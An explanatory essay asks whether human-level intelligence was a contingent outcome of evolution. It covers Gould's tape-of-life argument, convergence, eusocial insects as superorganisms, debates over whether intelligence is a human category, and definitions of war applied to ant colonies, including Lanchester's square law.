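# Was human-level intelligence an accident of evolution, and could insect colonies or other lineages have become dominant instead?

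## What does it mean to say that human-level intelligence was contingent?

Of all the species alive today, only *Homo sapiens* builds radio telescopes and nuclear reactors. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much luck went into that. Some think that if an earlier event in the history of life had gone differently, Earth might now have no technological species at all, or one very unlike us. Others think evolution was always likely to get there by some route, whichever animals happened to survive along the way. (The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris are the best-known advocates of the two views.)

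Human-level intelligence here means the capacity of a species to accumulate science and technology over generations, whatever its body or brain is like. An evolutionary outcome is contingent if it would probably not have occurred had earlier events gone differently. People who argue about contingency often mean different things by the word, and often have different outcomes in mind.

### Lineages, selection and convergence

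A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as the line leading to ants or the line leading to apes. Any two lineages share a common ancestor if traced back far enough. Although termites and ants live in fairly similar ways, Song, Ji and Su (2026), in *Phylogeny of Termites Inferred from Mitogenomic Data with a Large Taxon Sampling*, date their most recent common ancestor to more than 350 million years ago.

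Natural selection is the tendency of variants that suit their environment to leave more offspring. If short-legged lizards move better on thin twigs than long-legged ones, short legs will tend to spread among lizards that live on twigs. But selection can only act on variants that exist, and chance partly determines which ones do. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, count four basic processes. Mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes) produce variation, and natural selection and genetic drift (random change in how common a variant is) determine what happens to it. Only selection is deterministic in their sense. Even a useful mutation can disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry it.

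Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera eyes independently (Solé and Seoane, 2022, *Evolution of Brains and Computers*). When the lineages start from the same inherited genes and developmental machinery, biologists often call this parallel evolution instead. In a standard example, several Caribbean islands each have their own short-legged, twig-dwelling species of *Anolis* lizard. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, points out that repeated evolution can result partly from the limited range of forms a lineage can develop, as well as from selection.

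The line between the two is blurry, and Blount and colleagues use "convergent" for both, but the distinction matters here. If another ape evolved human-level intelligence, that would suggest that apes are a good starting point. An octopus evolving it would support the much stronger claim that very different starting points can lead to the same result.

### Two senses of contingency

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two claims behind this thought experiment.

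One claim is that evolution is unpredictable. Populations with the same ancestors and the same environment may evolve differently because different mutations arise, or because the same mutations arise in a different order.

The other claim, causal dependence, is that where a lineage ends up depends on where it started and what happened to it along the way. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it began. Gould thought the starting point does matter in evolution. Neither whales nor fish have legs, which would be no use to them, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis. Selection could work only with the variation that whales' ancestors supplied.

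An invented example helps to pull the two claims apart. Imagine four planets, each with animals and each with an asteroid nearby. Let $I$ be an impact and $T$ the later evolution of a technological species. Then the share of replays that produce such a species is

$$P(T) = P(I)\,P(T \mid I) + P(\text{no } I)\,P(T \mid \text{no } I)$$

| Planet | Chance of an impact | Chance of a technological species after an impact | Chance without an impact | Share of replays that produce one |
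|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| D | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On planet A the outcome is unpredictable, and the impact does not affect it. On planet B the asteroid is on a fixed course, so every replay from the same start produces a technological species. But that species would not exist without the impact, so nudging the asteroid off course beforehand would have prevented the species from evolving. Planet D, like the marble in the bowl, has neither kind of contingency. Planet C has both, because an impact makes a technological species twenty times as likely, but four in five impacts still don't produce one. This is close to Beatty's definition of the two senses combined, in which earlier events are necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but not enough to bring it about.

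On planet C, the probability of a technological species also depends on where the replay starts. It is 10.5% from before the impact and 20% from just after it. A claim that human-level intelligence was contingent therefore needs to specify a date. Of the replays on planet C that produce a technological species, about 95% had an impact (0.10 out of 0.105). Geologists in those replays would nearly always find a crater in their past, and might well conclude, wrongly, that impacts usually lead to technology.

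Jablonski calls the two senses "chance" and "history", and notes that chance becomes history: "today's chance event is tomorrow's initial state." Blount and colleagues likewise treat them as aspects of one property, path dependence, which comes in degrees. At the extreme, one event can rule an outcome out or make it inevitable.

There is some dispute about which version Gould had in mind. Blount and colleagues think Gould was mostly asking what would follow from a slightly altered start, while Beatty, in the later essay *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, argues for replays from an identical start. Gould's favourite case was *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal that lived roughly 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period. When Gould wrote, it was the earliest known chordate (the group that includes vertebrates). Many of its contemporaries left no descendants. If *Pikaia* had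 also left none, there might be no vertebrates, and, as *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* puts the argument, there would have been room for other, unfamiliar animals. Beatty seems to be right about this case, since Gould explicitly began the replay with the whole Cambrian fauna intact.

The difference isn't pedantic. If you begin by deleting *Pikaia*, you may find out what depended on its survival, but you learn nothing about whether its survival was lucky. The same goes for the asteroid and the dinosaurs: imagining it away is a method for working out what the impact caused, and no help at all with how likely the impact was. (*Pikaia* itself has since lost some of its importance. Palaeontologists have found fish-like animals in older rocks in China, so the fate of the vertebrates probably never hung on this one species.)

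### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose we have settled what "contingent" means. We still need to say which outcome was contingent, and there are at least four candidates:

- Would *Homo sapiens* evolve again?
- Would a humanlike animal evolve again, with human-level intelligence and also something like our body (upright, with grasping hands and a large head)?
- Would human-level intelligence evolve again in any body at all?
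- Would some lineage come to dominate without human-level intelligence?

*Homo sapiens* is one possible humanlike animal, and a humanlike animal is one possible bearer of human-level intelligence. So the probabilities can only go up as the description gets broader:

$$P(\textit{Homo sapiens}) \le P(\text{humanlike animal}) \le P(\text{human-level intelligence in any body})$$

One can therefore consistently think that *Homo sapiens* would never evolve again and that human-level intelligence almost certainly would. Gould's remark about "anything like Homo sapiens" is about our species or, on a generous reading, humanlike animals, so it doesn't settle whether a clever descendant of something else would have built the telescopes. Similarly, it is very plausible that there would be no humans without the asteroid, but that leaves open whether the surviving dinosaurs, or anything else, would have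 evolved human-level intelligence in the 66 million years since.

How broadly one describes the outcome does a lot of the work here. Blount and colleagues compare woodpeckers with the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Both make a living by locating grubs in dead wood, digging through to them and pulling them out. The woodpecker has a beak for this; the aye-aye, being a primate, has no beak and uses a finger to get the grubs out. Did the woodpecker's anatomy evolve twice? No. Did its way of life? More or less, yes. (This is also why it matters so much how one defines intelligence. A loose enough definition makes recurrence trivial.)

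The literature on life beyond Earth also mixes these questions. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* asks whether life on an Earth-like planet would always develop in a similar way, up to and including technological intelligence. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes two positions. One is that evolution finds similar solutions so reliably that organisms like Earth's are inevitable wherever life arises. The other is that intelligence requires several improbable steps and is therefore very rare. These can both be true, since a planet could have many fish-shaped animals but none capable of physics.

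Dominance doesn't fit on the same scale, because a lineage can dominate in some respects without any science. *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies* describes ants, with more than 14,000 named species, as arguably the most evolutionarily successful animals on land. If dominance means that kind of success, ants are already dominant alongside humans.

### Eusociality and the superorganism

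Ants come up in this debate mainly because they are eusocial, meaning that they live in colonies with overlapping generations, share the care of the young, and have some members that do not reproduce. All ants and termites are eusocial, as are some bees and wasps and a few shrimps and mole rats. Termites are not close relatives of ants; they evolved from within the cockroaches. *Hemimetabolous genomes reveal molecular basis of termite eusociality* compares the genomes of three termites and a cockroach with those of 16 other insects. In termites, the genes for producing and detecting pheromones (chemical signals) changed dramatically. Many of the molecular changes parallel those in ants and bees, though the details are very different. Eusociality is therefore itself a case of convergent evolution.

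A superorganism is a colony so integrated that one can treat it as a single organism. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler proposed the idea more than a century ago. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which he compared the queen to an animal's egg and the colony's specialised castes to the animal's tissues. *Superorganismal anisogamy* gives the modern version of the analogy, in which queens and males are the reproductive tissue and workers are the rest of the body.

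*Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* uses a strict definition of a superorganism, which not every eusocial colony meets. A larva's development must fix its future as queen or worker before adulthood, queens must mate only early in adult life and store the sperm, and workers must never mate. On this account, a lineage at this stage has passed a point of no return, because its workers can no longer leave to found families of their own. This bears on the question of human-level intelligence "in any body", because that body might be a whole colony, even if no single ant in it is clever.

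### A timeline

- **4.3 to 4.1 billion years ago: the last common ancestor of all living things.** Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, takes this range from a molecular clock, a method that converts genetic differences between species into time and uses fossils for calibration. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* describes a way to reduce the uncertainty, using genes that had already duplicated before that ancestor lived, so that each calibration applies at least twice. Life itself must be older still. In the rocks, Westall finds tenuous signs of it from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs from 3.5 billion.
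- **Perhaps 800 to 700 million years ago: animals.** Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, favour this range, although the oldest certain animal fossils are only 574 million years old. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, put the origin later, in the early Ediacaran, a period that began 635 million years ago. Much turns on whether fossil beds without animals show that there were no animals yet. Lole Durbin and colleagues examined a similar bed in Mongolia from a time when animals certainly existed, and found no definite animals there either, which weakens the case for the later date.
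- **150 to 140 million years ago: termites.** This is the estimate that Song and colleagues give. The oldest termite fossils, according to *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle*, are about 130 million years old.
- **At least 113 million years ago: ants.** That is the age Ferrari (2025), in *Researchers find oldest ant known to science*, reports for a fossil "hell ant" with scythe-like jaws, which Lepeco, Meira and colleagues (2025), in *A hell ant from the Lower Cretaceous of Brazil*, described. Song and colleagues place ants and bees 35 to 50 million years after termites, which works out at 115 to 90 million years ago. For ants, the fossil is compatible only with the very start of that range, and an earlier origin looks more likely.
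- **66 million years ago: the end-Cretaceous impact.** An asteroid or comet probably caused the mass extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs. The hell ants died out in it too, as Indiana Public Media (2025) notes, but other ants came through, and so did termites.
- **Roughly 25 million years ago: apes.**
- **About 300,000 years ago: *Homo sapiens*.**

Termite colonies are more than 100 million years older than the first apes. If human-level intelligence only took time, social insects would have had a long head start. But even ecological dominance came slowly to ants. According to the ant phylogeny paper, they remained a modest presence for their first 60 to 80 million years. Jablonski discusses such delays as clues to contingency, because a lineage may have a promising trait for a very long time before another change, in its own biology or its environment, lets it benefit from the trait.

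## Is intelligence a human category?

Saying that termites never reached human-level intelligence, despite a head start of 100 million years, assumes that intelligence is a real thing a lineage can reach. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt this in *What is intelligent life?*. They think "intelligence" is a label people apply to a set of separate traits, such as planning, communicating and making tools, that happened to help our ancestors survive. If they are right, whether intelligence would evolve again might depend on what people choose to call intelligent.

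### A label for what surprises us

Few would dispute Desmond and Haslam's starting point, that having a word doesn't guarantee there is one thing it refers to. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought all burnable things contained, but no such substance exists.

They then suggest an evolutionary reason why people have the word "intelligence" anyway. An early hominin on her own had little chance against a leopard. She did better if she noticed who in the group had survived leopards, and copied them or stayed close to them. It hardly mattered how they had survived, so long as the result was good and she wouldn't have predicted it. So our ancestors evolved to notice surprising solutions, and "intelligence" is our name for whatever we suppose produces them.

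This makes intelligence depend on what the observer expects. *Portia* jumping spiders can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. People who learn this tend to think better of the spiders, although the spiders were doing it all along. It also works in the other direction. Once researchers can explain an ant's clever-looking behaviour as a fixed response to pheromones, it stops looking clever. (Desmond and Haslam see the same pattern in people's attitudes to chess computers.)

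Intelligence has been compared to a rainbow. A rainbow exists, but only for someone with the sun behind them and water droplets at the right angle in front. The boundaries between its bands are partly cultural, since people disagree about whether turquoise is blue or green, and we see the bands at all only because our eyes have three types of colour-sensitive cell. On this view, intelligence is also real to us, but it is a set of overlapping abilities, and people draw the divisions between them.

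The comparison supports less than it seems to. A droplet bends red and violet light by different amounts whether or not anyone is watching, and a camera in the right place will record the result. People choose only how to divide up the spread of wavelengths.

Desmond and Haslam also make a biological claim, that the traits we recognise as intelligence occur together almost exclusively in modern humans. They explain this by the traits' separate histories. On their timeline, our last common ancestors with chimpanzees already used tools about 7 million years ago. Sharp stone tools followed around 3.4 million years ago, some kind of speech between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing within the last 10,000 years. Traits that appeared so far apart in time need not occur together in other lineages. In humans, skill with tools is a good sign of planning ability and numeracy because all three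 develop together in childhood, but a sea otter that uses a stone to open shellfish may have neither planning ability nor numeracy.

### Human yardsticks for animal minds

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) makes a related criticism of comparative psychology, the field that compares the minds of different species. Researchers in this field mostly look in other animals for abilities that humans have, such as causal reasoning, planning and self-control, and call these abilities "higher" or "advanced". Biologists don't generally describe locomotion or metabolism in this way. Barton and Barrett suspect that this vocabulary preserves the old picture of nature as a ladder with humans at the top. Some researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody seems to use crows as the standard for describing humans.

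The more serious part of their argument is about bodies. Psychologists comparing an octopus with a chimpanzee usually try to correct for differences in eyes, limbs and so on, and treat whatever remains as cognition. Barton and Barrett think nothing well-defined remains. In primates, for example, brain areas that handle vision also take part in attention, working memory and dealing with numbers, so it is unclear where seeing stops and thinking starts.

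They also describe a test of whether infants understand that a hidden object still exists. The infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches someone hide it in another and has to reach for the new place. A baby who fails can pass with weights on its arms, or when standing instead of sitting. If the test measured a stable concept in the baby's head, it's hard to see why the weights would matter.

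This complicates claims of convergence. If a crow and an ape both pass a planning test, the test strictly shows only that both animals got the food, not that planning evolved twice. The crow may have used a very different process that depends on how crows see and handle things, in which case the two animals share only our description of them. The octopus is an extreme case. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm goes on exploring in complex ways. Whether such an animal has a lesser amount of some human ability may be the wrong question.

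Barton and Barrett do accept that behaviour converges, and they don't object to calling behaviour intelligent as long as nobody infers a shared mental process from it. They also accept that chordates, cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) and arthropods (the group that includes insects) independently evolved complex central brains. These are the same lineages that evolved complex movement, which they think is no coincidence.

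Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, give a reason to think that test results reflect more than differences in bodies and senses. If such differences explained who passes and who fails, then close relatives should get similar results and distant relatives should get different ones. On several tests the pattern is closer to the reverse. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can keep track of a reward when someone moves it inside a closed container, while lemurs and ring doves fail. Bastos and Taylor admit that failures are hard to interpret. (Apes did far better at one tool task once the experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away.)

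This is a decent reply to anyone who thinks the tests measure only bodies, but a weaker one to Barton and Barrett, who can agree that apes and parrots both solve the problem and still doubt that they solve it the same way.

But human-level intelligence may not require a shared process. If octopuses developed science and technology through something utterly unlike human thought, they would still qualify. So convergence of behaviour, which Barton and Barrett allow, would be enough.

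### Defining the target by what it can do

Earlier writers had argued that so many unlikely steps led to humans that no other planet would repeat them. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), a printed exchange with the biologist Mayr, the astronomer Sagan replied that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence was for "the functional equivalent of humans", not humans themselves. He meant any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, whatever their chemistry, shape or number of limbs. He argued that there might be many routes to such creatures, and that even if each was unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial.

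To see how this could work, suppose that there are $N$ independent routes and that each has the same small chance $p$ of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a thousand routes and a chance of 1 in 10,000 for each, this comes to about 9.5%. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so the calculation can't show that radio telescopes are likely. It does show that even if the human route was very improbable, we can't conclude that the outcome was too without an argument that there are few other routes.

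Even a critic of Sagan's definition, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver, grants in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that it has a practical advantage, because we can look for other radio telescopes with our own. But it is too strict as a definition of human-level intelligence. People in 1900 had no radio telescopes, yet they were no less capable than their great-grandchildren. Mayr imagined aliens who signal to Earth until 1900, get no answer and wrongly conclude that nobody intelligent lives here. A radio telescope is therefore better treated as conclusive evidence of human-level intelligence than as part of its definition.

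Other definitions leave out technology and appeal to breadth. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarise a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to macaques. From a collection of at least 71 definitions, they adopt one on which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition does not refer to any particular species or body. But somebody still has to choose the environments and decide how much each one counts, and human preferences can easily influence those choices. For example, testing animals on puzzle boxes rather than ocean crossings would favour apes over Arctic terns.

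Breadth is also a different criterion from Sagan's. Rats survive in sewers, barns and ships, but no population of rats is close to doing physics. General problem-solving may well be necessary for human-level intelligence, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

### Do the traits go together in other animals?

The claim that intelligence is a collection of independent traits can be partly tested. If the traits are independent, knowing that a species uses tools should not help predict whether its members deceive one another.

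Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, checked this in 62 non-human primate species. They searched over 4,000 articles from a 75-year period and counted reports of new solutions to problems, learning from others, tool use, and extracting hidden food. For a fifth measure, deception, they used an existing compilation. They corrected the counts for the amount of research on each species, since some primates are studied far more than others. They also excluded most cases that would have counted under two measures, such as the invention of a new tool, because these would have automatically created a correlation between the measures.

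All five measures correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.74 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Reader and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the measures that captures the most variation between species. That combination captured 65% of the variation, compared with the little over 20% expected if the five measures had been unrelated.

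Closely related species tend to resemble each other, so Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis to allow for shared ancestry, and the figure fell to 53%. Removing the great apes made little difference. Species that scored highly on the combined measure also tended to do better in laboratory tests. When the researchers placed the scores on the primate family tree, high scores appeared to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

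That is fairly good evidence against complete independence, at least among primates. But Desmond and Haslam could reasonably object to the data. The search used keywords such as "novel", so it counted a behaviour only if a primatologist had found it worth remarking on, which is close to what Desmond and Haslam mean by surprise. If observers expect cleverness from macaques, they may report more of it under every heading. The laboratory results and the analysis without great apes reduce this worry, but I doubt any correction could remove it from data of this kind.

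Results from other work are weaker. In mice, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the leading factor across five learning tasks accounts for 38–43% of the variation between individuals. That sounds like a lot, but modest correlations are enough to produce it. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the leading component captures a share of

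$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185. A correlation of that size means that one ability accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another, but the leading component of five such tests would explain about 35% of the variation across them. *A Modular Mind?*, however, describes work on macaques and baboons, and separately on chimpanzees, in which no single factor could explain the differences in performance.

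Even a strong general factor wouldn't give us a scale with humans at the top. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that such a factor describes a population, not how general any one individual's abilities are. Barton and Barrett add that whatever separates humans from other animals is unlikely to be the same thing that varies in amount from one monkey to another. Reader and colleagues also didn't measure anything like mathematics or writing. So some of the traits in Desmond and Haslam's bag do occur together in other primates, but the full set occurs only in humans.

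### A class with one member

Sagan expects some aliens to be "functional equivalents of humans." Lineweaver objects that only one of the perhaps 100 million species that have ever lived on Earth fits Sagan's narrow definition, so there is little reason to expect creatures with a completely separate origin to fit it. Lineweaver adds that all our closest relatives live on Earth, so if they lack human-like intelligence, aliens are even less likely to have it.

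There is something right about this. A definition can't provide any evidence that something satisfies it. One could define the functional equivalent of an elephant as any creature with a two-metre gripping nose, and this would be no reason to expect such noses on other planets. (Lineweaver uses elephants' noses to make a similar point about brain size.)

But the same objection would once have applied to every trait that has since evolved several times. For about 100 million years, insects were the only animals capable of powered flight, and an observer using Lineweaver's reasoning would have concluded that flight was peculiar to insects. It later evolved in pterosaurs, birds and bats. A trait that has evolved only once may be a one-off, like the elephant's trunk, or the first of several cases, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

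Flight is also a problem for the kinship argument. Bats are much more closely related to whales than to dragonflies, but bats and dragonflies can fly and whales cannot. Kinship is a good guide to inherited traits, but not to convergent traits like flight, which evolve independently in separate lineages.

Lineweaver replies that animals that converge on Earth share billions of years of history, including much of their genetic machinery, so their convergence may reflect that machinery more than any general advantage of the trait. Aliens would not share it. This is a reasonable point about aliens, but it works against him on whether another lineage on Earth could have taken our place, because the other lineages here do share that machinery.

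In *The SETI Debate*, Sagan put a dilemma to Mayr that also applies here. If we can extrapolate from one planet, the one we know did produce a technological species. If we can't, the failure of Earth's other species to become technological is little evidence about other planets. This is slightly oversimplified, because Earth has many lineages, and their failures are evidence about how easily lineages here become technological.

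### Does a human category leave anything to discover?

Someone who accepts most of what Desmond and Haslam write might be tempted to reason like this:

1. Humans drew up the category of intelligence, for reasons peculiar to humans.
2. So whether something belongs to the category depends on humans.
3. So there is no fact about whether intelligence would evolve again.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because people's choice of a threshold doesn't affect the things above it. Mountaineers take a special interest in the fourteen peaks above 8,000 metres, a threshold that depends on the length of the metre, a fondness for round numbers and the effects of thin air on human lungs. But Everest would be just as high if humans had never existed, and a geologist could sensibly ask whether a replay of the Earth's history would produce mountains of that height.

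A category depends on people in the way the second step requires if changing the observers, but not the animals, changes what belongs in it. "Behaviour that surprises us" is such a category, since *Portia*'s route-planning drops out once everyone is used to it. The capacity to accumulate science and technology isn't, because a species with nuclear reactors still has them after observers lose interest. So Desmond and Haslam are right about intelligence if the word just means whatever surprises us, but the human-level intelligence that matters here is the capacity to accumulate science and technology.

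The third step also has a problem. Whether someone sees a rainbow depends on where they stand, but there is still a fact about whether a person in a given spot would see one. Similarly, one could ask whether a replayed Earth would contain behaviour that would surprise a present-day zoologist. The question is odd, but it has an answer if we specify the zoologist.

Human interest does affect which questions people ask. Grasses have spread across most of the world without planning anything, as Desmond and Haslam observe, and technology isn't more important to evolution because we happen to have it. People also picked out this capacity after finding that they had it. Most species are unusual in some way, so Earth was always likely to produce some unusual capacities, but that tells us very little about how likely this one was.

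The idea that intelligence is a collection of independent traits is more useful for estimating how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve. Suppose it requires five traits, and a lineage has a 10% chance of evolving each one. If the traits are independent, the chance of getting all five is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If they always evolve together, it is 10%. Desmond and Haslam's view, taken literally, is therefore a reason to think that human-level intelligence would rarely recur. That conclusion assumes there is a fact about how often it would recur. The correlations that Reader and colleagues found suggest that the true probability is somewhere between these two figures, but they come only from primates and leave out language.

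If Barton and Barrett are right that thinking is inseparable from a particular way of sensing and moving, then some bodies may be much better starting points than others. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building radio telescopes, and suggests that living underwater and having no hands may be part of the reason. If so, a count of large-brained lineages will overstate how many came close to human-level intelligence.

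## Are war, nuclear technology and dominance human categories too?

People defined the category of human-level intelligence, but whether a species belongs to it doesn't depend on people. We can check war, nuclear technology and dominance in the same way, by defining each without mentioning humans and then seeing what fits the definition.

A description can rely on human categories without using the word "human". In 1878, *Are Ants Civilized?* asked readers to imagine hearing of beings who lived in populous cities, laid out roads, posted guards, kept cattle, made war on their neighbours and enslaved the prisoners. Its point was that we would take these beings for humans, but they are ants. The description works only because nearly every noun in it names a human institution. If we replace "cattle" with "aphids" and "guards" with "workers that attack strangers", most of the effect disappears.

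### Defining war

War can be defined without mentioning humans. In Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare*, the biologist Mark Moffett defines it as a concentrated fight between groups in which each side risks being wiped out. *War as a system in nature* (MacQueen and Slee, 2022) defines it as mass, organised, mutual and lethal conflict between communities.

MacQueen and Slee took their list from the historian Margaret MacMillan's account of human war. MacMillan counts violence as war only if people carry it out in the name of a political unit. MacQueen and Slee count a colony as a political unit because it has its own territory and interests, but they drop the requirement that the violence be done in its name, which ants don't meet. One might suspect that they dropped it so that ants would qualify.

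The definition excludes army ants' hunting raids on worms and other insects' larvae, because the prey can't fight back in kind. It also excludes most chimpanzee raids. Moffett writes in Smithsonian magazine's *When It Comes to Waging War* that a party of chimpanzees typically creeps into a neighbouring territory and kills a single animal. Small bands of human hunter-gatherers often did much the same, and those raids weren't wars on either definition. The definitions therefore include some insect conflicts and exclude some human ones, which is hard to explain if they measure only how closely a fight resembles human behaviour.

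These definitions of war may also include more than anyone intended. Rival strains of bacteria kill each other with toxins in enormous numbers. Counting this as war would make war far older than ants, but whether it qualifies depends entirely on what "organised" means.

### Four kinds of ant conflict

| Conflict | Scale | Mutual? | Lethal? | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver ants defending a border | Colonies of up to 500,000 | Yes | Yes, sometimes for a whole colony | Yes |
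| Wood ants in spring | Up to thousands of deaths a day | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from skirmishes |
| Honeypot ant tournaments | Hundreds of ants over several days | Yes, until one side is far stronger | Rarely, until one side is far stronger | No |
| Argentine ant colonies near San Diego | About 15 million deaths in six months | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition |

Weaver ants are the clearest case. They live in the canopies of tropical forests in Africa, Asia and Australia, and a colony may occupy several trees. *From Ant Wars to Human Wars* (MacQueen and Slee, 2023) checks a filmed battle between two colonies against its definition of war, point by point. Older workers patrol the border. When raiders cross it, a guard releases a pheromone, and workers stream out of the nest. Some defenders spray formic acid, which stops the attackers, and the defenders then advance. According to Moffett,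 a worker returning from such a fight jerks its body at the ants it passes and lays a scent trail back to the battle. This seems organised enough to count as war, even though no ant has a plan for the whole battle.

Wood ant colonies in northern Europe are dormant in winter, and the boundaries between them become blurred. In spring the colonies fight until they have re-established the boundaries, and then usually live side by side for the rest of the summer. Sometimes, though, one colony destroys the other and eats the dead. The fighters come from the oldest generation of workers, which would soon have died anyway.

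Honeypot ants in the southwestern United States can avoid this. When two colonies compete for the same termites, workers from each side meet at a contested spot, stand high on their legs and circle one another for 10 to 30 seconds at a time. Large workers tend to come from large colonies, so the display gives some indication of which side would win, and the weaker side can retreat. If one colony outnumbers the other by about ten to one, it may invade, destroy the weaker colony and carry off its young. MacQueen and Slee present the tournaments as diplomacy and the invasion as the limit of diplomacy. By their own definition, though, neither is a war, because the tournament isn't lethal and the invasion is hardly mutual.

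Argentine ants are the most famous case and the least clear. The species has spread around the world in human cargo. One California population, usually called a supercolony, runs from San Francisco to the Mexican border and may contain a trillion ants. Near San Diego it meets a much smaller neighbour, the Lake Hodges colony, whose territory is about 30 kilometres around. Researchers monitored that border from April to September 2004. Whitfield's *Ant geopolitics* reports their estimate of 15 million deaths, on a front a few centimetres wide and several kilometres long.

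This comes to 2.5 million deaths a month. Moffett's later figure of millions a week is several times higher, though it may include other fronts. MacQueen and Slee write that the killing has gone on at this rate for a hundred years, making it the deadliest known war, but they extrapolate from a six-month measurement. Even if all 15 million dead in those six months came from the larger colony, they would be 0.0015% of its trillion members. The Lake Hodges colony may be at risk of destruction, but the larger one clearly isn't. Moffett's definition requires both sides to be at risk, so his own best-known example of an ant war doesn't really satisfy it. The example does satisfy MacQueen and Slee's definition, provided that the two sides are communities.

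Deborah Gordon, a biologist who studies harvester ants, denied in Boston Review in 2010 that any functional supercolony of Argentine ants exists. She and her colleagues had found that nests only 200 metres apart are genetically distinct, and that neighbouring colonies don't share food. She argued that the ants rarely fight because they are not very sensitive to small differences in smell. But in one laboratory, Argentine ants that ate a German cockroach took on its odour, and other Argentine ants attacked them.

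Moffett (2019) replied that biologists usually find the edge of a colony by seeing which ants accept each other, and that by this standard Argentine ant colonies are as distinct as those of most species. An ant moved from San Francisco to San Diego would be accepted there, while one moved a few centimetres across the Lake Hodges border would probably die.

Moffett and Gordon seem to disagree mainly about the word "colony". Moffett defines it by which ants tolerate each other, Gordon by which ants feed and breed together, and both may be right about how the ants behave. If a colony has to share resources, the San Diego front separates two large sets of small colonies, with a similar scent within each set, but the number of ants killed there is the same under either definition.

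### Numbers against strength

Moffett thinks that ant colonies shift from raids and displays to full-scale war when their population reaches somewhere between 10,000 and a few tens of thousands, and that human societies did so at about the same size. He suggests this is because large societies need fewer resources per member, which leaves spare labour for fighting. If that's right, war is a consequence of living in large groups and not a sign of human-level intelligence.

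Biologists have also used a piece of military theory to explain which ants fight and how. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester asked how much the number of fighters matters compared with how good each one is. Suppose that two armies have $A$ and $B$ fighters, and that each fighter kills opponents at a rate of $a$ or $b$. In the open, where several fighters can gang up on one, everyone is able to attack, so each side's losses depend on the size of the other side:

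$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-aA$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $aA^2-bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. An army's strength is therefore its fighters' effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of their number, which is Lanchester's square law. In a narrow tunnel, fighters meet one at a time and the rest have to wait. The quantity that stays constant is then $aA-bB$, so strength rises only in proportion to numbers (the linear law).

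If 1,000 large ants fight 3,000 small ones, each large ant has to be three times as effective as a small one to break even in a tunnel, and nine times as effective in the open.

In marauder ants, an Asian species, the largest workers can weigh 500 times as much as the smallest. If the food needed to raise a worker is proportional to its weight, a colony could raise 500 small workers on the food needed for one large one. Under the square law, the large worker would add more strength in open fighting only if it fought at least 250,000 times as well as a small one. Marauder ants put small workers at the front to hold enemies down and keep the large ones back to kill the enemies being held. Moffett describes research by Nigel Franks and colleagues that found the fighting of marauder and army ants consistent with the square law.

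Other species fit the linear law. Some ants raid the nests of much larger colonies to steal their young. These raiders are strong but badly outnumbered, and some release a chemical that disorganizes the defenders and stops them from ganging up. Leafcutter ants fit either law, depending on the attack. Against other ants in the open they send out many small workers, but when army ants attack from underground, large soldiers block the nest entrances and fight there one at a time.

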